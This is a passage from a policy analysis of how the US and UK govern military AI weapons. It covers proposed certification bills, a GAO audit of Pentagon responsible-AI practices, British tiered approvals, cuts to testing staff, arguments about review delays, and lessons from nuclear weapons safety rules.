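Certification is the strongest tool in the bill. The Pentagon could not field a weapon that selects and engages targets without human supervision until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had certified it. The director checks whether weapons work and isn't responsible for buying them. The Coons-Reed bill would replace the directive's three signatures at each stage with one, from the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who would consult the Vice Chairman only before fielding. Emil Michael held that post during the dispute with Anthropic. Relying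 on one official would make the review quicker but leave nobody else with the power to refuse.

The Senate committee wanted the independent test office to test AI weapons against adaptive enemies, but Liang reports that the administration's budget request would have cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Without more money for staff, the office would have to delay weapons or test them less thoroughly.

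### Speed

The military's main worry about new rules is delay. Under the Coons-Reed bill, a verification lasts three years. If 200 of the AI activities on GAO's list needed one, the under secretary would have to complete about 67 a year, or more than one a week, not counting new systems. Excluding systems that aren't weapons would reduce this workload, but it would also exclude much of the software that recommends targets.

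Frequent software updates make testing harder. Kelly's bill requires new tests after any "significant" update. If a drone's makers released one each month and each test took two weeks, testing would take 24 weeks a year. An enemy that changed its jamming every few weeks might always change it again before the drone's latest update had passed its tests. The Coons-Reed bill treats a "substantially similar" variant as already verified, which is faster but relies on someone judging similarity honestly.

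Supporters of the bills answer that tests can save time by finding faults before a weapon reaches the troops. They can also point to the exceptions for urgent defence. The HALO Act exempts supervised guns and missiles that protect bases and crews from sudden attack, unless the area they cover includes dense housing or essential civilian infrastructure. In those areas, reviewers would first have to certify that the weapon could distinguish military targets from civilians, and some delay seems sensible there. For example, a gun could be fielded quickly on a ship at sea, but the same gun would need the full review before it defended a base in the middle of a city.

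## Have tiered controls worked inside defence ministries?

Outsiders can't yet tell whether tiered controls on military AI have worked. Defence ministries have published some evidence on whether their staff follow the rules, but almost none on whether the rules catch dangerous systems or save lives.

| "Worked" could mean | What someone would have to measure | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch risky systems | Dangerous systems they stopped, and ones they missed | Almost nothing |
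| Staff follow the rules | Projects that completed the required steps | A small American survey and a British self-assessment |
| Fewer people die by mistake | Wrongful deaths with and without the controls | Nothing comparable |
| Useful systems arrive on time | Months that reviews add | Figures for weapons in general |

Success on one measure can hide failure on another. A team might complete every form for a program that still mistakes buses for troop carriers. Reviewers who rejected everything would catch every risky system, but they would also delay all the useful ones. The Pentagon doesn't reveal how many autonomous weapons its senior officials have approved or refused, so the most direct test of its strictest tier isn't available.

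### The October 2026 audit

The best American evidence is an audit that GAO, the congressional watchdog, published on 14 October 2026. It examined "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo from the Deputy Secretary of Defense set out six tenets that encourage, among other things, department-wide oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, told Eisner that the tenets are a memo, not a formal instruction.

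GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the survey dates as 12 June to 14 August 2025.

Six of the ten officials said their offices had identified risks in using their projects in operations. That may be a good sign, since a team that looks for risks usually finds some. The four offices that had found none could be more worrying, unless their projects were harmless or had barely started.

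Four officials said that none of the requirements for their project aligned with the tenets. Requirements define what a contractor must build. If they include software that spots a tank at three kilometres but not a warning to the operator when a detection is uncertain, the contractor has no duty to add the warning, and adding it later may be expensive.

Three of the ten officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, while the other seven said someone would. Without monitoring, a mistaken strike could be the first sign that snow or new camouflage is causing the software to make errors.

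Other answers were more encouraging. Every project had taken at least one step towards meeting the governance tenet, and nine of the ten parts of the department had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance.

GAO's ten projects are too few to show what is normal. Officials had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher. GAO didn't pick the ten at random, but even if it had, finding four without aligned requirements would be consistent with a true share of such projects between about 12% and 74%.

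The tenets also apply to all the Pentagon's AI, from payroll software to target recognition, so the audit tests high-stakes controls only indirectly. The 2024 White House framework, still in force during the survey, did have a high-stakes tier and required monitoring of the uses in it. If any of the three "don't know" projects belonged in that tier, its team was unsure about a binding duty, but GAO's findings are about the tenets and don't settle whether this was the case.

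The survey came before the war in Iran and Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, so it can't show the effect of either. The strategy also changed what the department means by "responsible AI", which now includes using models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military use. A future survey could therefore find that more projects comply, even if none had become safer.

### How Britain applies its sliding scale

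Britain's rules are closer to a tiered system, because JSP 936 requires more senior approval for riskier projects. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) covers the rules' first year and calls their implementation "formative". All 17 organisations in the ministry, from the Army to the office that makes sea charts, had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. Each officer submits a yearly statement backed by evidence that an auditor could check.

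The ministry concluded that its organisations handle ethical risk in different ways, but that these are appropriate to the risks they hold. This was a self-assessment, and it is hard to verify because the ministry's report doesn't state how many systems sit at each level of risk, how many were referred to ministers, or whether anyone refused one.

The biggest problem across all the officers' statements was a shortage of qualified people. Some organisations lacked the expertise to judge what suppliers were selling them, and the ministry was still working out how to turn its general policy into instructions for particular uses. The senior officers don't test or certify systems themselves, so they depend on project teams to recognise a serious risk and report it to them, which a team without an AI expert may fail to do.

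Organisations also said they urgently needed more consistent contract terms. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that military purchasing can put promises about responsible AI into effect, but only if governments design it to. For example, a contract could make a supplier hand over its test results before the ministry pays.

Britain also has a panel of outside experts, including an arms-control campaigner, to challenge the Ministry of Defence's AI policy. The ministry's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that the panel met on 3 December 2025 for the first time since February, and that members asked to meet more often. Ten months is a long gap for a panel advising on technology that changes this quickly, although the ministry was reorganising itself at the time.

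Discussion at the same meeting revealed a difficulty for any system of tiers. A guest speaker from SIPRI described AI that supports targeting decisions as high-risk. Participants agreed that it needs attention but warned that AI used earlier in the process can have an "invisible" influence on who gets attacked. Suppose a program translates intercepted phone calls, and a project team rates it as low-risk. If it mistranslates "wedding" as "meeting", another program may flag the venue as a militant gathering. The officer who reviews the target would need to know that a machine had translated the call. The panel discussed recording which AI systems had informed each decision, which would help with this problem.

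The UK Ministry of Defence keeps no central record of AI use in its policy documents. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. This is reasonable for drafting a memo and is little evidence of how the ministry treats weapons. But officials who don't track ordinary uses are less likely to notice when one of them becomes dangerous.

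In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, outside critics Cole and Wilkinson (2026) call for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain puts its policies into practice. Publishing the number of projects at each risk level would be an easy first step and need not reveal what any weapon can do.

### The people who do the checking

A strict tier needs staff who test systems, question the results and follow up after deployment. The Pentagon has been losing such staff while expanding its use of AI.

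The Responsible AI Division, which helps the rest of the department apply the tenets, had permission to fill ten posts, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The division doesn't have to review each of the 378 known projects, because the armed services do most of that work, but officials in the survey said that more access to expertise would help them.

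The department's council for coordinating this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), four parts of the department ran into problems during the gap that they thought collaboration would have eased. The Air Force, for instance, struggled to find out what others had done while it was building its own oversight structure. Officials blamed competing work, including a government-wide effort to manage AI risks, so the lapse looks more like a shortage of staff than a decision to abandon oversight.

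Two other complaints are more relevant to high-stakes uses. The Marine Corps said that tools for applying the tenets were not available on classified systems, where much of the most dangerous work happens. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models. Hiring more staff alone would not solve either problem.

In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still unfinished. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October.

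The AI office that oversees all this has also lost some independence. It used to report to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, but since August 2025 it has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is responsible for developing new technology. An official responsible for both developing and overseeing systems may understand them better, but also has a reason to approve them.

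Testing has suffered too. The independent test office was already short of people before the administration proposed cutting its budget. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop work that the law didn't require and to cut civilian staff, which left it with 46 people, about half as many as before. A further order in November 2025 called for less oversight of testing across the department. The armed services still have their own testers, so weapons will still be tested, but by the same services that want them.

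GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) found that the Pentagon's testing policies were out of date. Good commercial developers involve testers from the start and test repeatedly as the design changes. The policies largely failed to require this approach for the two purchasing routes that account for most of the Pentagon's spending on weapons, and GAO found no sign of it in the eight programmes it examined. Air Force testers said that programmes had traditionally received test findings only after the final report was signed. That would not work for a drone with monthly software updates, because the report might describe a version no longer in use. The audit covers weapons in general, but the Pentagon's testing office acknowledged in its 2023 plan that it needed new guidance for AI.

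Hegseth's cuts to the office that works to prevent civilian deaths make mistakes more likely and harder to count, because the office is losing the specialists who help commanders understand where civilians are and investigate strikes that may have killed them. The Pentagon will therefore find it harder to show that any of its AI rules reduce harm.

### Is slow review dangerous?

The Pentagon answers such criticism by arguing that delay also kills people. In January 2026 Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", and argued that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

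Testing delays can leave a base less protected. Suppose 100 enemy drones attack a base each year. Its guns stop 60, and a new AI system would stop 80. If the army spends a year testing the new system, 20 more drones get through. Testing is still worthwhile if it reveals that the system would have shot down a friendly helicopter, as the Patriot missile system shot down friendly jets in 2003, but commanders face those 20 extra drones either way.

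Evidence of delay is easy to find for weapons in general. In June 2025 GAO calculated that 79 major programmes were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable version. The average was ten years in 2019, so programmes got slower even though the Pentagon rewrote its purchasing rules in 2020 to speed them up.

Testing is less clearly to blame. Programmes often attribute delays to problems found in tests, but GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" because it exposes plans that were unrealistic from the beginning. If a missile can't find its target in rain, the fault causes the delay, and skipping the test would only pass the fault on to the troops. GAO also accepts that traditional testing comes too late to help developers work faster. It proposes testing earlier and more often, which would need more testers.

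None of these figures isolates the time that reviewers spend on AI. A six-month review would add about 4% to a 12-year programme, but it could use up most of the working life of a cheap drone that engineers redesign every few months. The Pentagon's complaint is therefore more convincing for small, fast-changing weapons than for large ones. The Air Force's experience during the council's gap suggests that too little oversight can also waste time, because each service has to work out its own rules.

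### Eighty years of nuclear safety rules

Rules on nuclear weapons are the military's oldest strict tier, and they have succeeded on the most important measure, since there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion. They are far more exact than the rules for AI. Since 1968, American designers have had to keep the chance of a warhead detonating unintentionally below one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a plane crash. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person must know enough to spot the other's mistakes.

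Some of the success was luck. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Eighty years without an accidental nuclear explosion doesn't rule out an average rate of one every 27 years, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance of such a record. The stronger safety devices that designers added after the early accidents are better evidence than the record alone.

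Procedures that depend on people have been less reliable. In August 2007 the Air Force meant to fly 12 cruise missiles with dummy warheads from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, where it was retiring them. Six of the missiles that staff at Minot took from storage had real nuclear warheads instead. The people who moved and loaded the missiles failed to check them properly, and an officer on the bomber inspected only the missiles under one wing, which were the dummies. The bomber sat overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana. Nobody noticed the mistake for about 36 hours.

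Several checks were supposed to protect those warheads. If four independent checks each miss a mistake one time in ten, all four will miss it only once in 10,000. But the checks at Minot were not independent, because people at each step assumed that somebody before them had already checked. The same could happen with an AI target list if the analyst trusts the software, the lawyer trusts the analyst and the commander trusts the lawyer.

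The strict rules failed at Minot because people treated real warheads as dummies, which the rules didn't cover. AI makes this kind of mistake easier, because an officer can turn a tool for summarising reports into one for choosing targets just by asking it a different question. Warheads are easier to classify because the United States has fewer than 4,000 in its stockpile, each with a serial number, and a warhead doesn't turn into a dummy or back again.

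The Air Force did at least discover and investigate its mistake, and it relieved several commanders of their posts. In June 2008, after a second failure in which the military had accidentally shipped nuclear missile parts to Taiwan, Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's top general and its civilian head. The service created a new command for its nuclear bombers and missiles the following year. But repairing the culture took time. In May 2008, nine months after the flight, the bomber wing at Minot failed the security part of a nuclear inspection, even though the whole service was on alert for mistakes.
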